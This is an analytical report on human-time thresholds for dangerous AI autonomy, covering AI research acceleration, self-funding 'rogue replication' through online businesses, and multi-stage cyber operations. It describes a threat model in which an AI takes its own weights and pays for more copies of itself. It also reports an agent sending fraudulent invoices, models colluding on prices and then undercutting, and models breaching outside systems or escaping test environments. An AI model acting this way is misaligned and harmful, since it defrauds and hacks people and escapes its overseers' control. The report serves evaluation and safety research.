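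Building and running together take 100 to 550 hours, which is consistent with the 116 hours or more that a replication seems to need. The whole project takes one person between one and five and a half months of full-time work, with a middle value of about 400 hours. A one-month threshold is therefore just below the bottom of the range.

The planning figure is most likely to be far off. If background thinking counts, and the speedrun contestant's 500 hours are at all typical, the middle value for the whole project would more than double. Few projects would be at the low or high end in every stage, so most should fall well inside the range, unless researchers underestimate their own time as much as software planners do.

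The stages of a project at a frontier laboratory are hard to separate, and the companies don't publish the hours their staff work on each one. Projects mentioned in the interviews last a month or several months. One researcher working for three months would spend about 500 hours, and ten people working for six months would spend about 10,000. A range of 500 to 10,000 person-hours seems reasonable for a project such as developing a new training method and testing it at scale, but the team sizes are assumptions. Training a new flagship model would take far more, because it combines the results of many such projects.

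As with the Bun rewrite, a total of 10,000 hours doesn't mean that a system needs a 10,000-hour time horizon. These figures are also for insiders. A newcomer would need extra time, which matters most at the low end of the range.

### One project or a programme of them

An AI that finished one research project would show impressive ability but would hardly change the speed of AI development. Progress comes from a continuing programme of projects, each of which makes a small improvement and influences what people try next.

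The NanoGPT speedrun is a small programme that is unusually well documented. By METR's estimate of the total effort, the average record took about 20 hours of work. The average record also cut the training time by only about 4%. An AI that could set one record would match about 20 hours of human work, but to replace the whole series it would have to keep finding new ideas after the easy ones had been used. Claude Opus 4.8 made a single improvement of about 1.5%, so it was still far from replacing the series.

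Cotra estimates how much AI would have to help a company's researchers to double the speed of its whole programme. Capabilities grow partly because companies use more computing power for training and partly because researchers find ways to get more out of it. If $a$ is the growth rate from research and $c$ the rate from extra computing power, overall progress is $a + c$. Doubling it while $c$ stays the same requires research to go faster by a factor of

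$$\frac{2(a+c)-c}{a} = 2 + \frac{c}{a}$$

The factor is 3 if research and computing power contribute equally, and 2.5 if research contributes twice as much. Cotra estimates about 2.5 to 3, but widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Research also needs computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that labour and experiments matter equally, so research speeds up with the square root of labour. Researchers would then have to become four to nine times more productive. As they use up the easier ideas faster, they would need still more help to keep up the new pace, which brings Cotra's estimate to roughly ten times. Cotra calls this estimate very uncertain, but it is close to METR's mark of a tenfold speed-up of researchers. Anthropic's mark of doubled progress and METR's tenfold mark may therefore describe about the same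 situation.

The Forethought interviews suggest that labour could matter less than Cotra assumes. If a 900-fold increase in labour makes overall progress two to 20 times faster, and research and computing power contribute equally to that progress, then research becomes three to 39 times faster. The speed of research would then be proportional to labour raised to a power between 0.16 and 0.54. Cotra uses a square root, which is a power of 0.5 and near the optimistic end of that range. At the pessimistic end, it would take the entire 900-fold increase to double the speed of overall progress.

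Recent evidence counts against the pessimistic end. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) used internal company data. According to the summary in Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR found that Anthropic's capabilities have advanced about twice as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with an uncertainty range of 1.3 to three times. METR also found that AI probably caused most of the acceleration, and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. If this is right, Anthropic doubled its rate of progress with far less than 900 times the labour.

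Outsiders can't fully check that conclusion. METR says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. According to Mowshowitz, the redactions included the analysis of bottlenecks, so the public can't tell why computing power hasn't held progress back as Forethought's interviewees expected it to. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment, had not seen the unredacted version either.

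Anthropic's research programme seems to have accelerated before any public model could replace the people running it. Six weeks before METR's assessment, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 described the model as "far from substituting for our research scientists and engineers". Anthropic also wrote that its internal measures had not shown AI causing a sustained doubling of progress. METR (2026) had tested the model on five tasks, including a budget version of the NanoGPT speedrun, and Anthropic considered METR's findings consistent with its own. METR's later assessment also included more capable internal models, which explains part of the difference.

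A whole project is therefore a poor reference activity for ruling out dangerous autonomy in AI research. An AI that can't complete a project alone may still do enough of the engineering across many projects to double the pace of the research programme, while people keep choosing the questions. To do that, its time horizon only has to cover the tasks people give it. Some of those tasks may take a person as little as 20 hours, the time spent on an average speedrun record, even when the full projects take hundreds or thousands of hours.

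## How long it takes to start and run a small online business

People who worry about rogue replication often use a small online business as the reference activity. An AI system that earned more than it cost to run could pay for its own computers indefinitely, so nobody could stop it by cutting off its funding. In METR's 2024 threat model, an AI system gets hold of its own weights (the numbers that make up the model) and runs outside its developer's control. It earns money, spends it on computing power, and runs more copies of itself, which earn more.

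Andon Labs, a San Francisco company that puts AI agents in charge of real businesses, says it built its first simulated business as part of a set of tests for dangerous abilities. The ability it cared about most was gathering real resources without human help (summarised in technews, 2026, *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由*).

### The break-even condition

An AI-run business supports itself if

$$R - V \geq K$$

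where $R$ is revenue over some period, $V$ is the cost of everything except computing, such as stock and advertising, and $K$ is the cost of the computing.

$K$ depends on how much the AI reads and writes. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra vs. Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), in September 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $10 per million tokens (pieces of words) that their newest models read and $50 per million that they wrote. In Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026), seven agents, each using a different model, spent 72 hours trying to make money. Together they read 274 million tokens and wrote 7.2 million.

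At the September prices, this would cost $3,100, or about $443 per agent ($148 a day). The actual bill was around $2,800. Each agent also spent about $51 on other things over the three days. To break even, an agent like this would have to take in about $165 a day, or roughly $5,000 a month. A shop that spends half of each sale on stock would need about twice that in sales.

An escaped system would have its own weights, so it would rent chips instead of paying a developer for tokens. If the model needs at least eight chips at $2.50 an hour each, the minimum bill is $480 a day, even when the business is idle. But one set of chips can run many copies at once, so the cost per copy could be well below $148. Breaking even would probably be harder for a lone copy than for a group that shares its chips.

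A system that only breaks even can keep running but can't pay for more copies of itself. If every copy earned 10% more than its costs each month, and spent the surplus on new copies that did equally well, the number of copies would double in about seven months. New copies would probably earn less, though, because they would compete for some of the same customers.

The condition also changes with the price of computing. If $K$ halves, some systems will start to break even without becoming more capable. So even a careful measurement of how long people take to start and run a business can't set a permanent threshold for when an AI could support itself.

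### Starting ends, but running doesn't

Starting an online business has a clear end if "started" means that the shop is online and can take payments. An evaluator could then time people doing it. A reasonable guess is 20 to 80 hours for someone who has done it before. A duration threshold makes sense here because the project's duration, D, has a definite value that a system's time horizon can reach.

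Running a business has no set end, so the human work it takes is a rate. If a shop takes 10 hours of work a week, D could be 43 hours, 520 hours or 2,600 hours, depending on whether we count a month, a year or five years. A threshold of one month of full-time work (167 hours) would fall at about the 17th week of running the shop, which is an arbitrary point.

The hours are also spread over mostly separate short jobs, such as answering a customer or reordering stock, which METR would count individually rather than as one long task. Some knowledge carries over between jobs, such as which supplier delivers late, but the total hours are still a poor measure of difficulty.

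How often the system makes a mistake that the business can't survive matters more. The illustrative system with a 40-hour horizon succeeds at 95% of one-hour tasks. If the shop needs ten of these tasks a week, the system will fail at about 26 in a year. Most failures might cost only a refund. If one failure in 26 is ruinous, the system has about a 37% chance of getting through the year without ruin. If one in 260 is ruinous, the chance is about 90%. The horizon is the same in both cases, and the chances differ only because a larger share of failures would ruin the first business.

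A threshold for running a business could instead require a system to cover its computing costs for six months without human help. This would measure calendar time rather than the length of a human task. Meeting it would be more like holding a job, which is one reason to consider thresholds that name a role.

### What human founders need

The US Panel Study of Entrepreneurial Dynamics is unusually good evidence because it recruited people before they knew whether they would succeed. For its second round, Paul Reynolds and Richard Curtin's team found 1,214 people who were trying to start a business in 2005 and 2006, and re-interviewed them every year until 2011. By the end, roughly a third had a profitable new firm, about half had given up, and the rest were still trying.

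These are calendar years, and many founders also had a job. Two years of work would be about 1,000 hours at 10 hours a week, or about 4,000 full-time. The panel also covered all kinds of businesses, so it is only a rough guide to how an online shop would do.

| Stage | Human figure | Kind of evidence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Opening an online shop | 20 to 80 hours | Guess |
| Reaching a profit | Roughly a third of founders within about six years | Panel study |
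| Running a business | About 52 hours a week | Survey of owners |
| Staying open | About 80% for one year, 50% for five | US government records |

The weekly hours come from a 2005 Gallup survey for the bank Wells Fargo. The last row comes from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which counts businesses with employees. Many online shops are one person's sideline, so they probably take fewer hours and may close more often.

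Most founders in the panel did not succeed in about six years, so there may be no number of hours in which half of them would have. This makes it hard to set a 50% threshold. Time horizons are based on the assumption that a competent person can do the task, but a competent person often can't make a new business succeed because too few people want to buy the product.

Timing only the successful founders would hide this. Suppose 33 out of 100 founders succeed after 800 hours each, 50 give up after 400, and 17 are still trying after 1,000. (The split roughly follows the panel, but the hours are invented.) The whole group would have spent about 1,900 hours per success, 2.4 times what the successful founders would report. Survival analysis can partly correct for people who abandon a programming task, because most of them would have finished eventually. It works less well here, because many business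 ideas would never make a profit however long the founder persisted.

The right figure depends on how the AI would succeed. A system that can recognise a good idea might need only the 800 hours, while one that has to try ideas until something works would need the larger figure on average.

### When AI ran the business

AI systems have done best in simulations. Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2* gives an AI agent $500 and an imaginary vending machine to run in San Francisco for a year. The agent has to find suppliers, negotiate by email, set prices, and cope with late deliveries and suppliers who try to cheat it. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra led with an average final balance of $15,515 over five runs. Andon Labs has estimated that a good strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times as much.

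Agents write 60 to 100 million tokens during the simulated year, which would cost $3,000 to $5,000 at GPT-6 Astra's price. GPT-6 Astra's profit would cover this unless the model also read more than about a billion tokens. It may well break even, but only in a market that Andon Labs designed. Models have improved quickly since Andon Labs began in late 2024, when one model concluded that someone had hacked its bank account and tried to contact the FBI.

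The first real test, Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), was much less successful. Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. It lost money, and staff talked it into selling tungsten cubes at a substantial loss. For the second phase, Anthropic used newer models and gave the agent better tools, including a record of what it had paid for its stock. It also made the agent research prices and delivery times before quoting them. By December 2025, loss-making weeks had largely disappeared.

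The agent still had a lot of help. People stacked the shelves, approved its purchases and sometimes rescued it from bad deals. The agent and its AI manager once nearly agreed to an onion contract that US law forbids, until a staff member told them. In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that people probably couldn't run the machine much better. But the machine was a fridge in an office full of friendly customers, which is about the easiest kind of retail.

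Businesses with rent and staff have done worse. In April 2026, Andon Labs opened a shop in San Francisco run by an agent based on Claude Sonnet 4.6. According to The Star's *What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (2026), the founders signed a lease at $7,500 a month and put $100,000 in the bank. Rent alone would use that up in about 13 months. The agent struggled with staff schedules and kept ordering candles. In September, Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) cited a report that the shop was losing money fast.

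Andon Labs also opened a café in Stockholm that April, run by an agent based on Google's Gemini. *The barista is human but an AI agent runs this experimental Swedish* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2026) reports that the café took in more than $5,700 in its first weeks, but had less than $5,000 left from a budget of more than $21,000. Much of the money had gone to one-off setup costs. *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can't turn a profit* (Tuutti, 2026) reports that by November the café had fewer than 10 purchases on most days, and that on many days its token costs matched or exceeded its revenue. On those days it failed the break-even condition, because it also had to pay for coffee, rent and baristas.

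### Fifteen online businesses in 77 hours

Andon Labs' *Make Me a Million-Bench* is closer to the reference activity, because the agents had to invent and start online businesses. According to Faisal's *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (2026), three models each started five businesses on November 30, 2026, with $1,000 per business. Every business had a bank account, a debit card, web hosting and a way to take payments. The rules banned unsolicited messages and required delivery within 24 hours.

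| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

All 15 businesses lost money. GPT-6.2 Astra lost the least by doing very little. It turned away a paying customer because it read the delivery rule too strictly. Claude Fable 5.2 sold mostly funeral programmes and energy permit reports for builders.

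These losses exclude computing costs. If each agent had used tokens at the same rate as Bottleneck Labs' agents, 77 hours at the September prices would have cost about $475 per business, raising the average loss from $183 to about $660.

Claude Fable 5.2 may still have been fairly close to covering its other costs. It turned 1.7% of advertising clicks into sales, compared with about 4% for a typical business run by people. Its 11 sales imply about 650 clicks, which at 4% would have produced 26 sales and about $1,640 in revenue, against spending of about $1,710. The real gap is probably somewhat larger, because this assumes that extra orders would have cost nothing to fulfil.

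The experiment also lasted only three days, and few human founders would be in profit by then either. All 15 agents got a business online, and five of the businesses made at least one sale. The results are decent evidence that these models can start an online business, but weak evidence about whether they could run one at a profit for a year.

### Freelance work as another source of income

An AI could also earn money by doing freelance projects. These have an agreed end and price, so a duration threshold suits them much better than it suits a shop.

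In October 2025, the Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI tested AI agents with the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects in fields such as game development, architecture and video animation. On average, each project had taken a professional about 29 hours and earned them about $630. The best agent produced work that a reasonable client would accept on 2.5% of the projects.

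At that rate, an agent would earn about $16 per project attempted. If each attempt used a day of computing at $148, clients would have to accept about 23% of the agent's work for it to break even, not counting the platform's fees. The result is over a year old and current agents almost certainly do better, so they may no longer be below 23%.

Software is a more favourable market. *LemonadeBench* (2026) describes SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark from early 2025 that used 1,488 freelance software tasks from Upwork, worth $1 million in total. Even then, the best model completed tasks worth about $400,000. Nobody paid it, though, and it didn't have to win the contracts. A real freelancer has to keep finding clients and persuading them to pay, which brings back the problem of continuing work.

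### When a person holds the bank account

A few minutes of human work can determine whether a business counts as autonomous. In Project Vend, Anthropic gave the agent no way to make payments, so a person had to approve every purchase. At a San Francisco business, the founders signed the lease and opened the bank account, then gave its agent a debit card.

A person who approves every purchase can stop the business at any moment. Someone who opens an account and hands over the card has done most of their part on the first day, though they could still close the account. Neither business shows that an AI could get its own account, but an escaped system might need only one person willing to open one for it.

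The agents' willingness to lie also affects how much human help they need. In the 15-business experiment, Faisal reports, GPT-6.2 Astra would not agree to websites' terms for its businesses and asked people for help 21 times. Claude Fable 5.2 refused to enter a false birth date on a form. Gemini 4 Neon did tasks that the other models passed to a person, but it twice made up a birth date. A model that depends on people because it won't deceive anyone might need much less help if training changed that behaviour. An evaluator trying to rule out danger should therefore probably ignore small formalities and ask whether the system could do everything else.

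### Income from fraud

An AI can earn money from fraud without being good at business. In Bottleneck Labs' experiment, an agent based on the Chinese model Qwen 3.8 offered to check people's code for faults. When email providers limited its messages, it sent strangers 50 invoices, totaling $12,350, for work they had not ordered. Bottleneck Labs cancelled all the invoices, and none of the experiment's seven agents earned anything from customers.

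The average invoice was for $247. If two of the 50 recipients had paid, the agent would have received $494, about what an average agent in the experiment would have cost to run at the September prices. The payment company might soon have reversed the payments and closed the account, so this would be a poor way to earn a steady income. But a system that can open new accounts could continue after one is closed.

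METR's 2024 threat model included fraud, such as business email compromise, as a source of income. In this type of fraud, criminals pose as a colleague or supplier and ask a company to send money. The FBI recorded about $2.9 billion of losses from it in 2023. An AI operation that took 5% of that would earn about $145 million a year, enough to run nearly 2,700 agents at $148 a day.

Milder dishonesty has also appeared in simulations. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) describes GPT-5.6 Sol suggesting a minimum price to its competitors and then selling below it. The time people take to run an honest business is therefore not a lower limit on what an AI needs to pay for itself, since a person might make a convincing fake invoice in a few minutes.

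### Success by luck

Many copies of an AI could each start a business, and a few might succeed by luck. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, 50 independent attempts have a 64% chance of producing at least one success. Someone who heard only about the successful attempt would badly overestimate what the AI could do.

Luck could still be enough for replication, because a lucky copy can pay for the ones that fail. At $660 per failed attempt, a 2% success rate means spending about $33,000 per success, and a 10% rate means about $6,600. Suppose a successful business makes $200 a week after costs and has a 2% chance of ruin each week. It would last 50 weeks on average and make about $10,000. That would pay for the failures at the 10% rate but not at the 2% rate.

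The 15 losses don't show which of these is more realistic. Even if the chance of success were 18%, all 15 attempts would fail about 5% of the time. Larger trials could give a more precise estimate, as long as the evaluators report every attempt and include computing costs.

### Income as a danger sign

Unlike a test score, income directly measures one of the things that rogue replication requires, so an evaluator doesn't have to assume that running a shop is as hard for an AI as a programming task of the same length. Earning income also means dealing with customers and suppliers who have their own interests. Wall Street Journal reporters manipulated the Project Vend agent into giving away its entire stock, exposing a weakness that few programming tasks would have revealed.

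But earning money is only part of rogue replication. An escaped system would also have to avoid investigators, which none of these businesses had to do. Ordinary companies that use AI to sell things under human supervision would also trigger an alarm based on income alone. An escaped system might not need a business if it could steal computing power or find a sponsor.

Low income is also a poor reason to declare a system safe. GPT-6.2 Astra earned nothing partly because it was cautious, and a test that forbids unsolicited messages can't show what a system would earn by sending them. Steady profits would be much more informative. An agent that controlled its own accounts and covered its computing costs for six months without human help would have shown that it could support itself financially, whatever its time horizon.

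## How long a multi-stage cyber operation takes

An escaped system that couldn't earn enough to rent computers might break into someone else's. That would take a multi-stage cyber operation, in which an attacker studies a target, gains access to one machine in its network, extends that access to others, and reaches a goal such as controlling the whole network. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) divides such an operation into seven stages.

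Evaluators treat multi-stage cyber operations as a marker of dangerous autonomy because each stage depends on what the attacker found in the earlier ones. This makes the work one connected task of the kind METR counts as long, and an attacker who can't recover from a failed step won't finish. Success is also easy to check. Taking over a company's network is more direct evidence of danger than running an online shop, because the takeover is itself harmful, whether the system acted alone or on someone's instructions.

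Published human durations for this activity run from a few hours to four months, mostly because they measure different things.

### Twenty hours on a simulated network

A cyber range is a simulated computer network that people or AI systems can safely attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, built one called The Last Ones. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the small company's network it simulates. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* puts the human time at 20 hours. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, gives roughly 20 hours for one expert attacking about 20 machines.

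The 20 hours is an estimate of active work rather than a measured time. The work starts after the attacker has access to the network. Nobody defends the range, and setting off alarms has no consequences for the attacker. An expert who had to break in and avoid notice would need longer, so the 20 hours probably covers only part of a real operation against a similar company.

### Timed security problems

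Timings are easier to get for single tasks, such as finding and exploiting the flaw in one program. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* describes a suite of such tasks. AISI timed experts on over a third of them and used experts' estimates for the rest. The longest task takes 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. AISI has few human timings for those six.

AISI uses the suite to calculate 80% time horizons, allowing a model 2.5 million tokens per task. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a horizon of 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that horizons had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Two newer models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, far exceeded this trend. Mythos Preview completed the six longest tasks every time, and GPT-5.5 completed five of them every time. Without the token limit, models now succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

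Lyptus Research, an Australian nonprofit, has also measured cyber horizons. Its founder, Peters, says the work drew on a study with ten professional security practitioners. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex had 50% horizons of about three hours with a budget of two million tokens. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, a summary of the study, reports that GPT-5.3-Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5 when Lyptus reran its failed tasks with ten million tokens. Some of that gain may have come from the second attempt rather than the larger budget.

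These horizons also depend heavily on the choice of tests. In June 2025, Peters (2025) used five existing benchmarks and found a 50% horizon of only six minutes for the best models. Three hours is 30 times as long. If horizons doubled every 5.7 months, as Lyptus estimates for recent models, eight months of progress would make them less than three times as long. Most of the remaining factor of about ten probably came from changes in the tasks and the testing method.

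Human times can also become outdated. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes research in which people had eight hours and the best chatbots of August 2025, and still found the harder security challenges very difficult. People without security expertise can now solve all of those challenges with AI agents.

### Weeks or months undetected

Records of real attacks show much longer durations. Mandiant, a security company owned by Google, reports dwell time each year, meaning the time between an intruder's entry and discovery. Its *M-Trends 2026* (2026) gives a global median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11. Espionage cases and cases involving North Korean IT workers averaged 122 days, according to a summary by Endigest.

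There are 2,928 hours in 122 days, almost 150 times the estimate for The Last Ones, but an intruder works for only some of them. One hour a week would add up to about 17 hours, and two hours a day to 244. The intruder spends the rest of the time waiting, perhaps for something worth stealing to appear or because hurrying would attract attention.

Dwell time also depends on the defenders. Mandiant (2026) links the rise in the median to some intruders staying hidden for longer, often in equipment that companies rarely monitor. Skilled intruders usually have longer dwell times, although skill shortens most tasks. If an evaluator used dwell time as D, better detection would shorten dwell times and so lower the danger threshold, even though it makes attacks harder.

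Some other industry figures are also poor measures of work. Mandiant's average "time-to-exploit" for 2025 was minus seven days, according to Positive Technologies' *M‑Trends 2026 report* (2026), because attackers routinely use flaws before a fix exists. Endigest reports that the usual delay before one criminal group hands its access to another fell from over eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. That change removed a wait, but it is weak evidence of how much skilled work an attack needs.

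An older study comes closer to measuring how long the work takes. In 2017, Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND examined more than 200 exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. The median time from finding a flaw to having a working exploit was 22 days. This is also calendar time, but at eight hours per weekday it would be about 126 hours. The figure is now mainly of historical interest. According to The Deep View, the security company CrowdStrike found that attackers target 88% of known flaws within two days.

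| Human duration | Figure | What it measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Longest task in AISI's suite | 12 hours | Active work on one self-contained problem |
| The Last Ones | About 20 hours | Active work from first access to takeover, with no defenders |
| Developing an exploit (2017) | 22 days | Calendar time from finding a flaw to a working exploit |
| Dwell time, all cases | 14 days | Calendar time from entry to discovery |
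| Dwell time, espionage and North Korean IT workers | 122 days | Calendar time from entry to discovery |

None of these figures includes preparation. ReliaQuest, a security company, describes attackers spending days manually researching a target's staff before they break in. If that research takes 16 to 40 hours, getting in takes between almost no time (with a stolen password) and 126 hours (with a new exploit), and taking over the network takes 20 hours, the whole operation takes about 36 to 186 person-hours. This is a rough guess, and active defenders would add an unknown amount of time. A one-month threshold would be near the top of this range, so falling below it would not show that an AI is unable to carry out such an operation.

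### AI results on the ranges

AI systems went from never finishing AISI's easier corporate range to reliably solving a much harder one within 2026.

| Range | Model | Complete solutions | Budget or typical cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 100 million tokens, about $85 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 100 million tokens |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
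| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer version | 3 of 10 | Up to 100 million tokens |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | None | Not given |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | $429 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | $168 |

The results on The Last Ones are a rough test of whether a length of 20 expert hours predicts a task's difficulty for AI. METR's noisy estimate of Opus 4.6's horizon was about 12 hours, which implies a 40% chance of success at a 20-hour task on the illustrative curve with a slope of 0.8. Lyptus's cyber horizon of about three hours implies 18%. All ten attempts failed, which fits the second prediction better and suggests that a horizon from the same field is more useful. But an agent tends to get similar results each time it tries the same task, so ten attempts at one range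 are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of ten different ranges.

Small gains in reliability can have a large effect on an operation with so many steps. Suppose every step succeeds with probability $p$, and one failure ends the attempt. The chance of completing all 32 steps is then $p^{32}$. Mythos Preview's first result, 30%, corresponds to a $p$ of 96.3%, and the newer version's 60% corresponds to 98.4%. Cutting the failure rate per step from 3.7% to 1.6% therefore doubles the chance of a takeover. Real steps vary in difficulty and an AI can retry them, but this calculation still gives a figure close to the observed one. It predicts that the first version would complete 18 steps on average, and AISI observed 22.

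Zero Energy was a harder test because AISI had not planted a route for the attacker to find. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models solved it in every completed run. They experimented and built their own tools, something AISI had not seen models do on its earlier ranges. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives median running times of 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50.

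These are hours of AI running time, so they can't serve as D. AISI spent five months building and securing the range, but Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that comparing five hours with five months compares solving a test with building one. AISI could not say precisely how much harder Zero Energy is than The Last Ones, so its most impressive result can't be placed clearly on a scale of human hours.

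The test was also easier than a real attack in some ways. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a configuration mistake gave the models more initial access than intended. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, notes that the network had automated protection but nobody responding to incidents, and that it was small, with no cloud services or real users. A small network takes less work to explore but offers fewer ways in. AISI considers the results a lower limit on what the models can do.

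OpenAI's top danger level for cyber capability, "Critical", doesn't need a duration. According to Thesis9, one criterion is that a model, given only a high-level goal, can devise and carry out a new attack on a well-protected target from start to finish. An evaluator can apply this criterion without knowing whether a person would need 20 hours or 200, though someone still has to decide which targets count as well protected. AISI concluded that its results support OpenAI's "Critical" rating.

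### AI-run intrusions into real networks

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that attackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations and got into a few of them. Claude did most of the work, while people chose the targets and made the main decisions. Smith (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that AI agents can now do "the work of entire teams of experienced hackers". Anthropic did not say how many hours such a team would need.

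Several intrusions in 2026 began as tests of AI models. In July, Fortune (2026) reported that Claude models had entered the systems of three outside organisations during evaluations. Two of them had not noticed, and Anthropic was still trying to reach the third. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its models had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Booz Allen, a model in that incident found new flaws and escaped its test environment by itself.

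Most of these incidents needed much less skill. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that by September, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all reached real systems during security tests, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords. OpenAI says that in a July evaluation, AISI identified 19 events in which models went beyond the scope of the test, two of them involving GPT-5.6 Sol. That model never solved Zero Energy. Failing a difficult range is therefore weak evidence that a model will stay within the limits of a test or be unable to enter an easier target.

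The clearest timing comes from the security startup Cathedral. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems in October through other companies' software and reached salary details and internal messages in under 12 hours.

Anthropic disputes how much this shows. *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese news report from 凤凰网 that draws on The Washington Post, says Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached limited parts of its sales, personnel and IT systems. Anthropic said Cathedral had not reached customers' conversations with Claude, the code of Anthropic's AI systems or the model weights. It said its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It also accused Cathedral of exaggerating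 the national security implications and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for reporting flaws. Cathedral, which sells AI security tools, replied that it had kept its data access to a minimum. Alex Stamos, the security chief at another AI company, reviewed Cathedral's draft report and thought the problem was significant.

Anthropic also said Cathedral had spent several days failing to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to the other companies' products. If those attempts took three days, the whole effort took up to 84 hours, seven times the advertised figure. As with METR's human timings, counting only the successful attempt understates how long the work took. It is also unclear whether people or agents decided to switch targets, which matters for judging how autonomous the operation was.

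Criminals have adopted similar tools. In September the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had not yet seen attacks rise as fast as software makers were issuing fixes. By November it had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). It said none of the weaknesses were new, but AI had made attackers faster and more persistent and lowered their costs. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, examined a year of real AI-enabled attacks and questioned whether technical sophistication is a good guide to how dangerous an attacker is. The same doubt applies to expert hours, which mostly measure difficulty.

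### When speed decides the outcome

An expert-hours figure is the same whether an attack takes an afternoon or a month, but defenders may stop only the slower one. Suppose they shut an intruder out $r$ hours after entry. If the takeover needs $t$ hours of human work, and the attacker gets through $s$ hours of that work per hour of calendar time, the attacker finishes first when

$$\frac{t}{s} < r$$

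A lone expert working eight hours a day would need about 52 hours, including two nights, to complete a takeover that requires 20 hours of work. An AI system working five times as fast, without breaks, would need four hours. Defenders who respond after 24 hours would stop the expert but not the AI, although both attempted a 20-hour task.

AI isn't always that fast. GPT-6 Astra's median run on Zero Energy lasted nearly two days. But GPT-6.2 Astra's 15.4 hours is less than a twentieth of the 14-day median dwell time, so most victims in Mandiant's records would have noticed an attack that fast too late. Greater speed doesn't necessarily mean greater ability. *The best human hacking team still out-solved the best AI team* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that in security contests run by the training company Hack The Box, teams with AI help solved challenges faster, but the best human team solved more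 of them.

### One success among many targets

*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) says that attackers need only one success, but that they must get through all of a target's defences. Which of these matters more depends on whether the attacker needs a particular target. A spy may want one company's files, and each failed attempt could alert that company. An escaped system looking for computers could use almost anyone's, so it could move on to another target after a failure.

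Suppose a system breaks into 2% of the organisations it attacks. If each attempt cost $168, the cost of a GPT-6.2 Astra run, each success would cost $8,400 on average. With the same success rate, a human expert paid $150 an hour for 20 hours per attempt would cost $150,000 per success.

A system could succeed at 2% of 20-hour operations with a time horizon much shorter than 20 hours. The horizon would be nine minutes on the illustrative curve and about 3.5 hours on Ord's curve, which falls much faster. Neither curve is reliable at success rates so far from 50%, but on both, a threshold set at a 50% time horizon of 20 hours would miss such a system by a wide margin.

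AISI estimates that a 100-million-token run with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model anyone can download, would cost $1.19. Paying one expert for 20 hours would cost as much as about 2,500 runs. But DeepSeek V4-Pro got less far on The Last Ones than Claude Sonnet 4.5, and if it always stalls at the same step, more runs would not help it finish.

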